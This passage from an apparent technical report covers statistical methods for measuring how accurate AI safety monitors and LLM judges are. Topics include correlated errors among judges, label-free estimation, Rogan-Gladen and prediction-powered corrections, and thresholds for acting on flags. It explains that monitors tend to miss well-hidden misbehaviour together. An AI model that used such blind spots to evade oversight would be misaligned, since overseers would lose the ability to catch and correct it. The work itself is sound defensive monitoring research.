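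Hui and Walter tried the design on two skin tests for tuberculosis, using 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium study. They estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 71.7% of the second had the disease, and that the first test missed 3.4% of cases and the second missed 3.1%. Among 362 patients whose tuberculosis had been confirmed by laboratory culture, the tests missed 3.0% and 3.3%, close to the estimates.

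*Confusion Matrices and Accuracy Statistics for Binary Classifiers Using Unlabeled Data* (Evans, 2022) describes how to use the design for classifiers. Besides independence, the design requires each classifier to have the same error rates in both populations. A developer couldn't use a weak agent's outputs as one population and a strong agent's as the other, because verifiers miss far more of a strong model's mistakes, as Zhou and colleagues found. Adding planted attacks to one population would raise its base rate, but it would also change the monitors' sensitivity if the attacks were easier to spot than real misbehaviour. The equations also have a second solution in which good and bad are swapped, so the developer has to assume that at least one monitor is better than chance.

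With three or more overseers, one population is enough. Three monitors produce eight cells, of which seven are free, and there are seven unknowns. The usual method comes from Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, who developed it for errors in patient records. For monitors, it works as follows:

1. Guess the true state of each action, for example by majority vote.
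2. Treat the guesses as gold labels, and calculate the base rate and each monitor's sensitivity and specificity.
3. Use those figures to calculate the probability that each action is bad.
4. Return to step 2, counting an action with a 70% probability of being bad as 0.7 of a bad action. Repeat until the figures stop changing.

Step 3 starts from the odds implied by the base rate. Each flag multiplies them by Se/(1 − Sp), and each pass multiplies them by (1 − Se)/Sp. Suppose the base rate is 10% and three monitors each have a sensitivity (Se) of 0.80 and a specificity (Sp) of 0.95. A flag then multiplies the odds by 16 and a pass by 0.21. An action with two flags and one pass has an 86% chance of being bad, and an action with three flags has a 99.8% chance. If the monitors were exact copies, however, three flags would be no more informative than one, and the true figure would be 64%.

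### When two monitors miss the same actions

Suppose two monitors each miss 20% of bad actions, with miss rates m₁ and m₂, and let r be the correlation between their misses. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula for shared errors, which in this case is:

both miss = m₁ × m₂ + r × √(m₁(1 − m₁)) × √(m₂(1 − m₂))

Suppose two monitors each miss 20% of bad actions. If their errors are independent, 4% of bad actions get past both (0.2 × 0.2). If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, 12% do (0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16). The second monitor still helps, because one monitor alone would miss 20%, but three times as many bad actions get past both as with independent errors.

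Two monitors' misses can have a correlation of 0.5 even if the monitors have nothing in common. Suppose a third of bad actions are well hidden, each monitor independently misses 60% of those, and both catch everything else. Each then misses 20% of all bad actions, and both miss 0.6 × 0.6 of the hidden third, which is 12% of the total. Any difference in difficulty between bad actions can therefore break the independence assumption.

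The label-free methods overestimate judges' accuracy when the judges share mistakes. According to *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026), if errors are independent given the true state, the covariance between two judges' verdicts is π(1 − π) × J₁ × J₂, where J₁ and J₂ are their values of Youden's J. Under that assumption, the judges agree more than chance predicts only because both sets of verdicts are correlated with the true state. Shared mistakes make the judges agree more often, which raises the estimated J.

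For example, suppose two monitors with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 check two deployments. Their false alarms are independent, but their misses correlate at 0.5. With unlimited data, the Hui-Walter equations give these results:

| | True value | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of each monitor | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Specificity of each monitor | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Base rate in the first deployment | 10% | 8.8% |
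| Base rate in the second deployment | 30% | 26.3% |
| Bad actions both monitors miss, per 1,000 actions in the first deployment | 12 | 0.8 |

The estimates reproduce all eight cell frequencies exactly, so checking the model's fit would not reveal the error. Adding a third, equally accurate monitor with independent errors doesn't solve the problem either. In the first deployment, the Dawid-Skene model would estimate a sensitivity of 0.91 for the original pair and 0.80 for the third monitor, so it would give more weight to the two monitors that share mistakes.

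### How often language models share mistakes

Gupta and Joshi report in their survey that nine frontier judges carry about two effective votes. The figure comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, who tested models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the errors of n judges have the same variance and every pair correlates at r, the variance of their average error is 1 + (n − 1)r times what it would be under independence. The average is then as precise as one from this many independent judges:

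effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

On RewardBench, a test in which judges choose the better of two responses, the average correlation between the nine judges was 0.44, so they had 9/(1 + 8 × 0.44), or 1.99, effective votes. On MNLI, where they judged whether one sentence follows from another, the correlation was 0.39, which gives 2.18 effective votes. Adding more judges of the same kind would hardly help, because the number of effective votes can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which is 2.3 for a correlation of 0.44.

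Even unanimous verdicts were much less reliable than they would be if the judges erred independently. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 MNLI items and were wrong on 9.1% of those, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. Kohli took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the right answer, so some of these errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences. But ambiguity can't explain the whole effect, because the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on items where at least 80% of annotators agreed.

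The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of MNLI items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and 70.7% for the Dawid-Skene method. On RewardBench, the best judge scored 95.5% and the panel 92.7%, but a developer would need gold labels to know which judge was best.

Newer models share even more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 RewardBench pairs. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, and all three made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independence predicts. They compared this panel with others on the same pairs:

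| Panel | Judges | Error correlation | Effective votes | Majority-vote accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 3 | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| Those three plus three Gemini models | 6 | 0.44 | 1.88 | 90.0% |
| Small open-weight models | 5 | 0.20 | 2.77 | 70.5% |
| All eleven | 11 | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

The number of effective votes measures independence, not accuracy. The five small models together had almost twice as many effective votes as GPT, Claude and Grok together, but their majority vote was wrong more than four times as often.

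Larger surveys also find that models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different developers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although 98.4% of questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

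An overseer can also share mistakes with the system it oversees. Kim and colleagues used some of the models as judges and graded other models' answers against the judge's own. The judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same developer, because they accepted wrong answers that they would also have given. This is differential error, and it could distort a comparison between two agents if one is built on the same model as the monitor.

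### What reduces or reveals shared errors

The evidence is weak for the most obvious remedy, choosing monitors from different model families. Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs of probes from 15 open-weight models on true-or-false claims. With one type of probe, pairing across families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both probes accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Cutting Kohli's panel to the best judge from each family left it with 1.93 effective votes, fewer than the full panel had.

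The formula for joint misses shows why diversity may achieve so little when the more independent monitor is also less accurate. Suppose a developer replaces the second monitor, which misses 20% of bad actions, with one from another family that misses 30%. If the correlation falls from 0.5 to 0.3, the share that both monitors miss barely changes, from 12% to 11.5%. Mixing strong and weak judges has the same drawback. In a study by Hossain and colleagues, a mixed panel had twice as many effective votes as the six frontier judges, but GPT, Claude and Grok alone were still more accurate on RewardBench. On a second dataset, about response safety, the mixed panel did best, with 71.3% against 68.0%.

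Giving the overseers different inputs seems more promising, but few studies have tested it directly. Gorbett and colleagues found that two probes accepted the same false claim less often than two models judging by their text output (9.1% against 13.3%). The probes did better because they were more accurate, as their errors were at least as correlated as the text judges' errors. The study did not pair a probe with a text judge. Gao combined a probe with a text-based monitor, and together they caught more high-stakes requests than the monitor alone. *JuryProbe* (2026) goes further by checking factual claims against evidence when a panel's decision to accept them is riskier.

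Contradictions can reveal some shared errors without gold labels. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If two models each accept both claims, they must share an error. On three datasets, between 8% and 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and the check alone could prove that at least 2% to 11% were false. The check can't detect errors when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

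Collecting a few gold labels is the best-supported way to correct for dependent errors. In simulations in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, the average error of a label-free estimate rose from 0.0085 to 0.0343 as the judges' errors became more dependent. With human labels for a random 10% of cases, the average error stayed below 0.01. Labels can also be used to predict a panel's accuracy. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured the error correlation in juries of repeated votes from one model. Predictions of a jury's accuracy were typically off by 8 to 9 percentage points when errors were treated as independent, and by less than 1 point when the correlation was included.

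Using labels to reweight the votes has been less successful. Gupta and Joshi describe a method that beat majority voting on most benchmarks by adjusting for correlated judges, but the methods Kohli tested made little difference. Hossain and colleagues used about 100 labels per dataset to choose between voting rules, and selected plain majority voting for all eight factuality datasets.

The average correlation can also be misleading. In one test, Hossain and colleagues altered the reference answers so that a group of judges with the same bias was wrong together more often. The average correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07, as if the judges had become more independent, but the majority's decisions became less reliable. Counting joint errors directly is therefore safer. If a developer runs 100 known bad actions past two monitors that each miss 20%, about 4 joint misses would be expected if their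 errors were independent. Finding 12 would give a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 20% for the true joint miss rate, which excludes the 4% expected under independence. The test cases need to include well-hidden misbehaviour, because the monitors are most likely to miss it together.

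## Estimating how often bad behaviour occurs

The share of an agent's actions that a monitor flags can differ from the share that are bad, because it includes false alarms and leaves out misses. A developer who knows the monitor's error rates can use simple algebra to estimate the true rate from the flag rate.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

The monitor flags bad actions at a rate equal to its sensitivity and fine actions at a rate of one minus its specificity, so:

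flag rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives the relation from the first section, flag rate = J × true rate + (1 − specificity). Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / J

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Suppose a monitor has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, so J is 0.75, and it flags 8% of an agent's actions. The estimated true rate is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1)/0.75, or 4%. At that rate, 400 of every 10,000 actions are bad. The monitor would flag 320 of those and 480 of the 9,600 fine ones, for a total of 800, which matches the observed 8%.

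The raw flag rate is twice the true rate in this example, but it can also be too low. False alarms and misses cancel when the true rate is (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity), which is 20% for this monitor. The flag rate is too high when the true rate is below 20% and too low when it is above 20%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* calculates that this crossover is at 75% accuracy for a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. That judge therefore overstates the accuracy of models below 75% and understates the accuracy of models above it.

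The formula sometimes gives an impossible answer. If the monitor flagged only 4% of actions, the estimate would be −1.3%, because 4% is less than the 5% false positive rate. Analysts usually report such a result as zero. A negative estimate can arise by chance, but it may also mean that the monitor's specificity is higher on current traffic than it was on the calibration set. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* points out that the formula gives no answer when J is zero, because it divides by J.

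The correction extends to overseers that sort cases into several categories, such as levels of severity. Instead of two error rates, the analyst uses a table of the probabilities that the overseer assigns each category to cases from each true category, and inverts it to estimate the true proportions. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* simulates a judge that avoids extreme ratings and sorts 1,000 conference papers into six categories. The judge put 312 papers in "weak accept", where 250 belonged, and the correction reduced the estimate to 265. Each additional category needs its own labelled cases, so analysts may have to merge rare categories.

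### How uncertain the corrected rate is

The estimate inherits uncertainty from the monitored traffic and from the calibration set. The same paper gives the approximate variance:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − π)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + π² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / J²

Here p is the flag rate among n monitored actions, π is the true rate, Se and Sp are the sensitivity and specificity, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of fine and bad cases in the calibration set. The standard error is the square root of the variance, so it is roughly proportional to 1/J. If J halves and everything else stays the same, the interval doubles in width.

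Suppose the monitor has read 10,000 actions, and the developer estimated its error rates from 300 fine cases and 100 bad ones. The 95% interval around the 4% estimate is ±3.3 points, or 0.7% to 7.3%. An analyst who treated the error rates as exact would report ±0.7 points. About 94% of the variance comes from uncertainty about the specificity, because nearly all the actions are fine. Monitoring a million actions instead of 10,000 would narrow the interval only to ±3.2 points. Narrowing it to ±1 point would take about 3,600 labelled fine cases.

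Analysts often ignore this uncertainty, even in medicine, where the correction is decades old. According to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, several common intervals treat sensitivity and specificity as known. Rogan and Gladen's interval allows for estimated error rates but performs poorly because it relies on a normal approximation. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* uses a later version that adds a few imaginary successes and failures to each count, which makes the interval more reliable in small samples.

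The paper tested this interval in simulations with 1,000 judged answers, 200 calibration cases and 21 different true accuracies. At each one, the corrected interval contained the true accuracy close to 95% of the time. The interval around the raw score almost never did, except near the few accuracies where the judge's errors cancelled out.

It then estimated how often people preferred each of six models on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two anonymous models' responses. It used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and a random 10% of the human votes for calibration. Over 100 random splits, the correction reduced the average bias for all six models, and the intervals contained the true win rate at least 95% of the time. But the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to separate models of similar quality.

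With intervals that wide, a developer might do better to use its human labels on a random sample of current traffic and count the bad cases directly. In the running example, 400 labels used this way would give an interval of about ±1.9 points, compared with ±3.3 from the corrected flag rate. The paper derives when the correction is more precise than direct counting, assuming unlimited monitor readings and the same number of human labels for each method. If the monitor's two error rates are equal, the correction is never more precise unless J is above about 0.71. At a J of 0.8, it is more precise for true rates between 17% and 83%, but at a true rate of 4%, J would have to exceed 0.93.

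None of the seven judges the paper tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, although GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark. The Rogan-Gladen correction is therefore mainly useful when a developer can't label a random sample of current traffic or wants to reuse old labels month after month.

### Using a random sample of labels

A developer who does have a random sample of labels can combine it with the monitor's readings without estimating sensitivity or specificity. Prediction-powered inference (PPI), for example, uses the labels to estimate the difference between the monitor's flag rate and the true rate, then subtracts that difference from the flag rate.

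Suppose the monitor flags 8% of 10,000 actions, and reviewers label another 400 chosen at random. The monitor flags 36 of those 400 (9%), while the reviewers find that 18 of the 400 are bad (4.5%). The monitor has overstated the rate by 4.5 percentage points in the sample, so the estimate for the traffic is 8% − 4.5%, or 3.5%.

This estimate is right on average, but it gives the monitor too much influence. Most of the flags are false alarms, so the flag rate varies between samples largely for reasons unrelated to bad behaviour. A refined version, PPI++, starts from the labelled rate and adjusts it by only part of the difference between the two flag rates:

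estimate = labelled rate + λ × (flag rate in traffic − flag rate in sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the monitor. The best value depends on how much more likely a flagged action is to be bad than one that passed. For this monitor, the best value is about 0.38, so the estimate becomes 4.5% + 0.38 × (8% − 9%), or 4.1%.

Estimators based on the efficient influence function (EIF) are derived from statistical theory and give nearly the same answer. An influence function describes how much each case moves an estimate, and the efficient one gives the smallest possible variance in large samples without further assumptions. The analyst replaces each reading with the average gold label for labelled cases with the same reading. For this monitor, every flag would count as roughly 0.40 of a bad action and every pass as 0.009. The analyst then averages these values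 over all the actions and adds the average remaining error in the labelled sample.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* proves that for yes-or-no readings, the EIF estimator and PPI++ with the best λ are equally precise in large samples. Both are more precise than ordinary PPI, which in turn is more precise than Rogan-Gladen. The paper's formulas give the following 95% intervals for the running example, with a true rate of 4%, 400 randomly chosen labels and 10,000 other monitored actions:

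| Method | Interval |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | ±3.1 points |
| Ordinary PPI | ±2.3 points |
| Human labels alone | ±1.9 points |
| PPI++ or EIF | ±1.6 points |

Rogan-Gladen and ordinary PPI both do worse than using the human labels alone, and PPI++ does only about 15% better. The monitor provides many readings, but they give little information about an event this rare.

The paper's simulations used judges with sensitivities and specificities between 0.6 and 0.8, and samples of 2,000 cases, of which 1%, 5% or 10% were labelled. When a judge's two error rates were equal, PPI++ and EIF intervals were typically 35 to 55% narrower than ordinary PPI intervals. When sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, giving a J of 0.2, Rogan-Gladen intervals were roughly ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals.

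The same paper also tested the methods on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. It labelled a random 10% of the 414 to 494 votes per pair and repeated this 1,000 times. The judges' J ranged from 0.14 to 0.46. For two of the three pairs, the interval around GPT-4o-mini's or GPT-5.2's raw verdicts could miss the true value every time. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide for PPI++ and EIF, 35 to 44 for ordinary PPI, and 76 to 96 for Rogan-Gladen, the widest of which is useless for estimating a percentage. The better methods were also limited, because even a judge with a J of 0.46 could reduce the variance by only about a fifth compared with using labels alone.

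EIF estimators have a clearer advantage when the overseer gives a score. If true quality rises unevenly from one score to the next, a single λ can't capture the relation between score and quality. In the paper's simulations, all the corrected methods remained reliable in that case, but estimating the average true value separately for each score gave narrower intervals than PPI++.

### When the labelled cases differ from the traffic

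The ranking changes if the labelled cases are not a random sample of the traffic being measured. Suppose the developer labelled a random sample last quarter, when 10% of actions were bad, and the true rate has since fallen to 4%. The monitor's sensitivity and specificity have not changed. It flagged 12.5% of actions last quarter, overstating the rate by 2.5 points, and flags 8% now. Ordinary PPI subtracts the old 2.5 points and gives 5.5%. PPI++ and EIF rely more on the old labels and give 7.2%. Rogan-Gladen gives the correct rate of 4%.

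The errors are larger when the developer has deliberately added bad cases to the calibration set. If half the calibration cases are bad, ordinary PPI would estimate 15.5% and PPI++ about 24%. PPI relies on how often the monitor's readings are wrong overall, and EIF relies on how often flagged or passed cases turn out to be bad. Unlike sensitivity and specificity, these rates depend on the base rate.

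*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* confirmed this in a simulation that held true accuracy at 50% in the evaluated answers and varied it from 25% to 75% in the calibration set. Rogan-Gladen stayed unbiased, while ordinary PPI did not. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) compared Rogan-Gladen with its own method, which learns how a judge's numerical scores relate to gold labels. Its own method was biased by −0.14 when 30% of the calibration cases were positive and by +0.14 when 70% were. Rogan-Gladen's average bias stayed below 0.007. When the calibration and evaluation sets had the same share of positive cases, the paper's own method needed far fewer labels than Rogan-Gladen for the same precision.

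Rogan-Gladen loses this advantage when the monitor's error rates change. If specificity falls from 0.95 to 0.93 and the developer doesn't notice, the monitor will flag 9.9% of actions and the estimate will be 6.6% instead of 4%. Old labels don't help PPI either. The developer needs new labels from current traffic, and if they are a random sample, PPI++ and EIF will make the best use of them.

A change in the mix of tasks can shift both the base rate and the error rates. If the developer knows each action's task type, they can give more weight to labels from types that have become more common. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) develops PPI estimators for this situation, which existing versions don't handle in general. Weighting requires every type of case to have some chance of being labelled, a condition that *Demystifying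 Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) calls positivity, so it can't correct for a tool that the agent started using after the labelling ended.

| How the labelled cases differ from current traffic | Rogan-Gladen | PPI++ and EIF |
|---|---|---|
| They are a random sample of it | Right on average, but imprecise | Right on average and most precise |
| Only the base rate differs | Right on average | Biased |
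| The mix of task types differs | Biased if error rates vary by type | Biased unless weighted by type |
| The monitor's error rates have changed | Biased | Biased |

A developer who can label a random sample of current traffic should therefore use PPI++ or EIF. Rogan-Gladen is better for old or deliberately enriched labels, but only if there is good reason to think the error rates have stayed the same.

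### Comparing two models

Suppose a developer wants to know which of two models misbehaves more, and the true rates are 4% and 8%. A monitor with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 on both models will flag 8% of the first model's actions and 11% of the second's. As in the first section, the apparent gap is the true gap multiplied by J, so 4 points becomes 3. Dividing the apparent gap by J recovers the true one, and the developer doesn't need to know the specificity separately. The same calculation works for comparing one model across two months.

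Now suppose the monitor's specificity is only 0.91 on the first model, perhaps because that model writes unusual but harmless code. The first model's flag rate becomes 0.80 × 4% + 0.09 × 96%, or 11.8%. The second model's rate is still 11%, so the safer model looks worse.

Correcting both flag rates with the second model's error rates doesn't solve this. It gives 9.1% for the first model and 8% for the second, so the ranking is still wrong and the false gap is wider than in the raw figures. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derives the error from borrowing another model's rates:

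error = [π × (difference in sensitivity) − (1 − π) × (difference in specificity)] / J

π is the true rate for the model being corrected. Each difference is that model's value minus the borrowed one, and J is also borrowed. In the example, the error is 0.96 × 0.04/0.75, or 5.1 points. Dividing by J undoes attenuation but also magnifies any mismatch between the models.

Fiedler measured the effect on questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with known answers. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the questions, and a judge read their reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the right answer. A random third of the questions served as the calibration set. With Mistral Large as the judge, the estimates of Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's were as follows, in percentage points with 95% intervals:

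| Method | Maths (true gap +0.3) | Biology (true gap +4.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan-Gladen, with Qwen's error rates for both models | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan-Gladen, with separate error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to 8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) |
| PPI++, with separate labels | −0.7 (−5.0 to 3.4) | +14.2 (9.0 to 19.5) |

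In biology, the judge accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. The raw verdicts therefore ranked the wrong model higher, and the shared correction more than doubled the false gap. With separate error rates, the result was no longer confidently wrong, but the interval was over 100 points wide because the judge's J on Gemma's answers was only 0.09. PPI++ identified the better model but exaggerated its lead. With a judge this weak, PPI++ relies mostly on the labelled questions, so part of the exaggeration may come from which third of the questions was labelled.

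The maths result is more worrying in practice because the usual check would not have prevented the mistake. J was 0.40 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen, and the 95% interval for the difference included zero, so a developer could reasonably have concluded that one calibration set was enough for both models. But the shared correction gave Qwen a clear lead when the models were almost equally accurate. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them, but treats a small difference as necessary but not sufficient for sharing a calibration set.

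*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) found statistically significant differential error, meaning that a judge's error rates differed between two AI agents, in 10 of 90 combinations of a judge and a pair of agents, after adjusting for the number of tests. The judges tended to make the gap between Llama and stronger agents wider than equal error rates would have. For the Claude–Llama pair, the five judges with significant differential error shifted the gap by 7.5 to 12.2 points. Corrections that carried error rates over from other agents failed because those rates differed between agents.

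One calibration set can therefore serve several models only if the monitor has the same sensitivity and specificity on each of them, and checking this requires labelled cases from every model. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in specificity from 0.95 to 0.91, a developer would need about 630 labelled cases of acceptable behaviour per model. With that many labels, the developer can usually correct each model's estimate separately, so sharing a calibration set saves little labelling in a one-off comparison. It saves more when the developer checks the models once and then monitors them for months, as long as neither the models nor their tasks change.

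PPI++ does not avoid this problem. Fiedler shows that if PPI++ has to use another model's labels, the only value of λ that removes the bias is 1/J, which turns the estimator into Rogan-Gladen.

### Error rates known only as ranges

Developers often know only roughly how accurate a monitor is. Suppose it flags 8% of actions, its sensitivity is somewhere between 0.70 and 0.90, and its specificity is between 0.93 and 0.97. The estimated true rate falls when the assumed sensitivity rises and rises when the assumed specificity rises, so the extremes are at the ends of the ranges:

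- Lowest: sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.93 give 0.01/0.83, or 1.2%.
- Highest: sensitivity 0.70 and specificity 0.97 give 0.05/0.67, or 7.5%.

If the ranges are right, the true rate is between 1.2% and 7.5%, ignoring sampling error in the flag rate. Most of this uncertainty comes from the specificity. If the developer knew it was 0.95, the true rate would be between 3.5% and 4.6%, even with the same wide range for sensitivity. If the specificity could be as low as 0.92, false alarms alone could explain all the flags, and the lower bound would be zero.

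Ranges can also be enough to rank two models. Suppose the monitor flags 11% of a second model's actions. Calculated on its own, the second model's true rate is between 4.8% and 11.9%, which overlaps with the first model's range. But if the monitor has the same error rates on both models, the gap between their true rates is the 3-point difference in flag rates divided by J, which is between 0.63 and 0.87. The second model's true rate is therefore 3.4 to 4.8 percentage points higher. This ranking depends entirely on the assumption of equal error rates.

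Different groups of cases may need different ranges of assumed error rates. *From Alarms to Probabilities* (2026), a study of faults in industrial machines, applied the Rogan-Gladen correction to human reviewers' labels separately for easy and hard recordings. It assumed false positive rates of 5 to 10% for the easy groups and 15 to 30% for the hard one. On a blind test of the hardest cases, the false positive rate was 58%, which a single average across all cases would have hidden.

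*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses the ranges to improve a single estimate, whereas bounds treat every value within a range as equally acceptable. The method finds the true rate, sensitivity and false positive rate that together make the observed labels and readings most probable, with sensitivity and false positive rate each restricted to a permitted range. By default, these ranges are 75% credible intervals calculated from the human labels. The restriction prevents a small labelled sample from pushing the estimate towards implausible error rates.

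If the developer in the running example knew the error rates exactly, the same 400 labels and 10,000 readings would give an interval of ±0.7 points instead of ±1.6. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) found a similar pattern in tests of whether a model's failure rate is below a set limit. PPI usually beat a test that used estimates of the judge's error rates, but it did not beat one that used the exact rates.

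However, wrong ranges cause a bias that more data will not remove. Narrow ranges therefore help most when labels are scarce, and with enough labels the unconstrained estimate becomes more accurate than the constrained one. Shen and colleagues show that when bad behaviour is rare, errors in the assumed false positive rate matter most. At a true rate of 4%, such an error biases the result 24 times as much as an equal error in the assumed sensitivity.

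The gains were modest in experiments that estimated how often a small model misclassified toxic comments and how often another model, Alpaca-7B, gave unsafe answers. The constrained method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods, equivalent to having about 10% more labels. A version that estimated error rates separately for cases where the judge was more or less confident reduced it by up to about 30% when labels were scarce. Most of that extra gain probably comes from separating easy cases from hard ones, which PPI++ can also do. The theoretical analysis covers fixed error rates, but the default method uses ranges estimated from the same labels, so the evidence for it is empirical.

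### When there are no flags to correct

All these corrections of old or shared labels work only if the flag rate changes with the true rate. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a commercial system where it did not. The system was an AI agent that took orders for a Singapore coffee brand, with a language model as its built-in judge. The automatic check for failed conversations reported none in 100 test conversations, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them, including problems with customers' carts and order confirmation.

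With a flag rate of zero, the Rogan-Gladen formula gives zero or below, whatever the specificity. The check never flagged these defects, so its sensitivity to them was in effect zero. It also raised no false alarms, so J is zero and the formula becomes 0/0.

When a monitor flags nothing, the upper limit on the true rate of defects depends on the monitor's sensitivity. Suppose a monitor never raises false alarms and flags none of 100 randomly chosen conversations. If its sensitivity is 0.80, the true rate is below about 4%, with 95% confidence. If its sensitivity is 0.20, the limit is about 15%. If its sensitivity is zero, every conversation could contain a defect.

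The judge had detected many of the problems. In 125 of 220 conversations, it wrote a note about a suspected bug. Of these notes, 114 described defects in the cart or in order confirmation, and the judge filed 113 of those under "brand voice" because its scoring form had no suitable category. The automatic check used neither the scores nor the notes, and reported a failure only when the agent crashed, did not respond or broke a fixed rule. A developer could have estimated a defect rate by calibrating the notes against human review, but not from the check's output, which did not reflect them.

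Zhang and colleagues also calculate how high the true failure rate could be when a check reports a low but non-zero rate. In another batch, the check had caught 2 of 9 recurring problems, and they put its overall sensitivity at about 0.2. If such a check reported failures in 10% of conversations, the true rate would be between 29% and 56%, depending on the exact sensitivity and on where the specificity fell between 0.95 and 1. They present this only as an illustration. Nobody had measured the specificity, and the sensitivity was the share of recurring problems caught, not the share of individual bad cases, which the formula requires. The test conversations also contained more difficult situations than ordinary customer traffic would.

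## Deciding what to do about a single flag

The corrections in the previous section give an estimate of how many of an agent's actions are bad, but they don't show which flags are false. Someone deciding whether to stop an agent after one flag needs to know how likely the flagged action is to be bad and how harmful each possible mistake would be.

### How many flags are correct

The share of flags that are correct follows from Bayes' rule:

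share correct = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

The numerator is the share of all actions that are bad and get a flag, and the denominator is the total flag rate. For the monitor from the first section, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, the answer depends heavily on the base rate:

| Base rate | Flags per 10,000 actions | Correct flags | Share correct |
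|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,250 | 800 | 64% |
| 1% | 575 | 80 | 14% |
| 0.1% | 508 | 8 | 1.6% |

At the lowest base rate, perfect sensitivity would raise the share of correct flags from 1.6% to only 2.0%, while cutting the false positive rate from 5% to 0.5% would raise it to 14%.

*StepShield* (2026) compares two monitors for rogue agents on a test set where 8.1% of cases are bad. A language model judge catches 95.4% of the bad cases and flags 5.6% of the harmless ones, so about 60% of its alerts are right. A pattern-matching guard catches 86% of the bad cases but flags 78% of the harmless ones, so only 8.9% of its alerts are right, slightly more than the 8.1% expected from flagging cases at random.

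*PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can predict unethical actions before an agent carries them out. It also sets a minimum standard for a useful monitor. When 8% of cases are bad, the monitor should miss no more than 25% of them, and at least 70% of its flags should be correct. A monitor that catches exactly 75% of bad cases would need a false positive rate below about 2.8% to meet the second condition. None of the models tested met both conditions.

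### When a flag is worth acting on

A flag can justify a block even if it is probably wrong. Suppose that blocking a fine action costs F and letting a bad one through costs M. If the probability that an action is bad is p, blocking costs (1 − p) × F on average and allowing costs p × M. Blocking is therefore cheaper when:

p > F / (F + M)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/11, or 9.1%. The threshold should also vary with the action, because wrongly deleting a production database does far more harm than overwriting a scratch file.

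Someone who could see the true state would block every bad action and nothing else, and so would pay neither cost. The loss from noise, or regret, is the expected cost of acting on the monitor's reading minus the expected cost of acting on the true state. Per action, it is:

regret = base rate × (1 − sensitivity) × M + (1 − base rate) × (1 − specificity) × F

At a base rate of 10%, the monitor above produces 20 misses and 45 false alarms per 1,000 actions. If one miss is as bad as ten false alarms, the regret is equivalent to 245 false alarms. It would be 900 if every action were blocked and 1,000 if every action were allowed.

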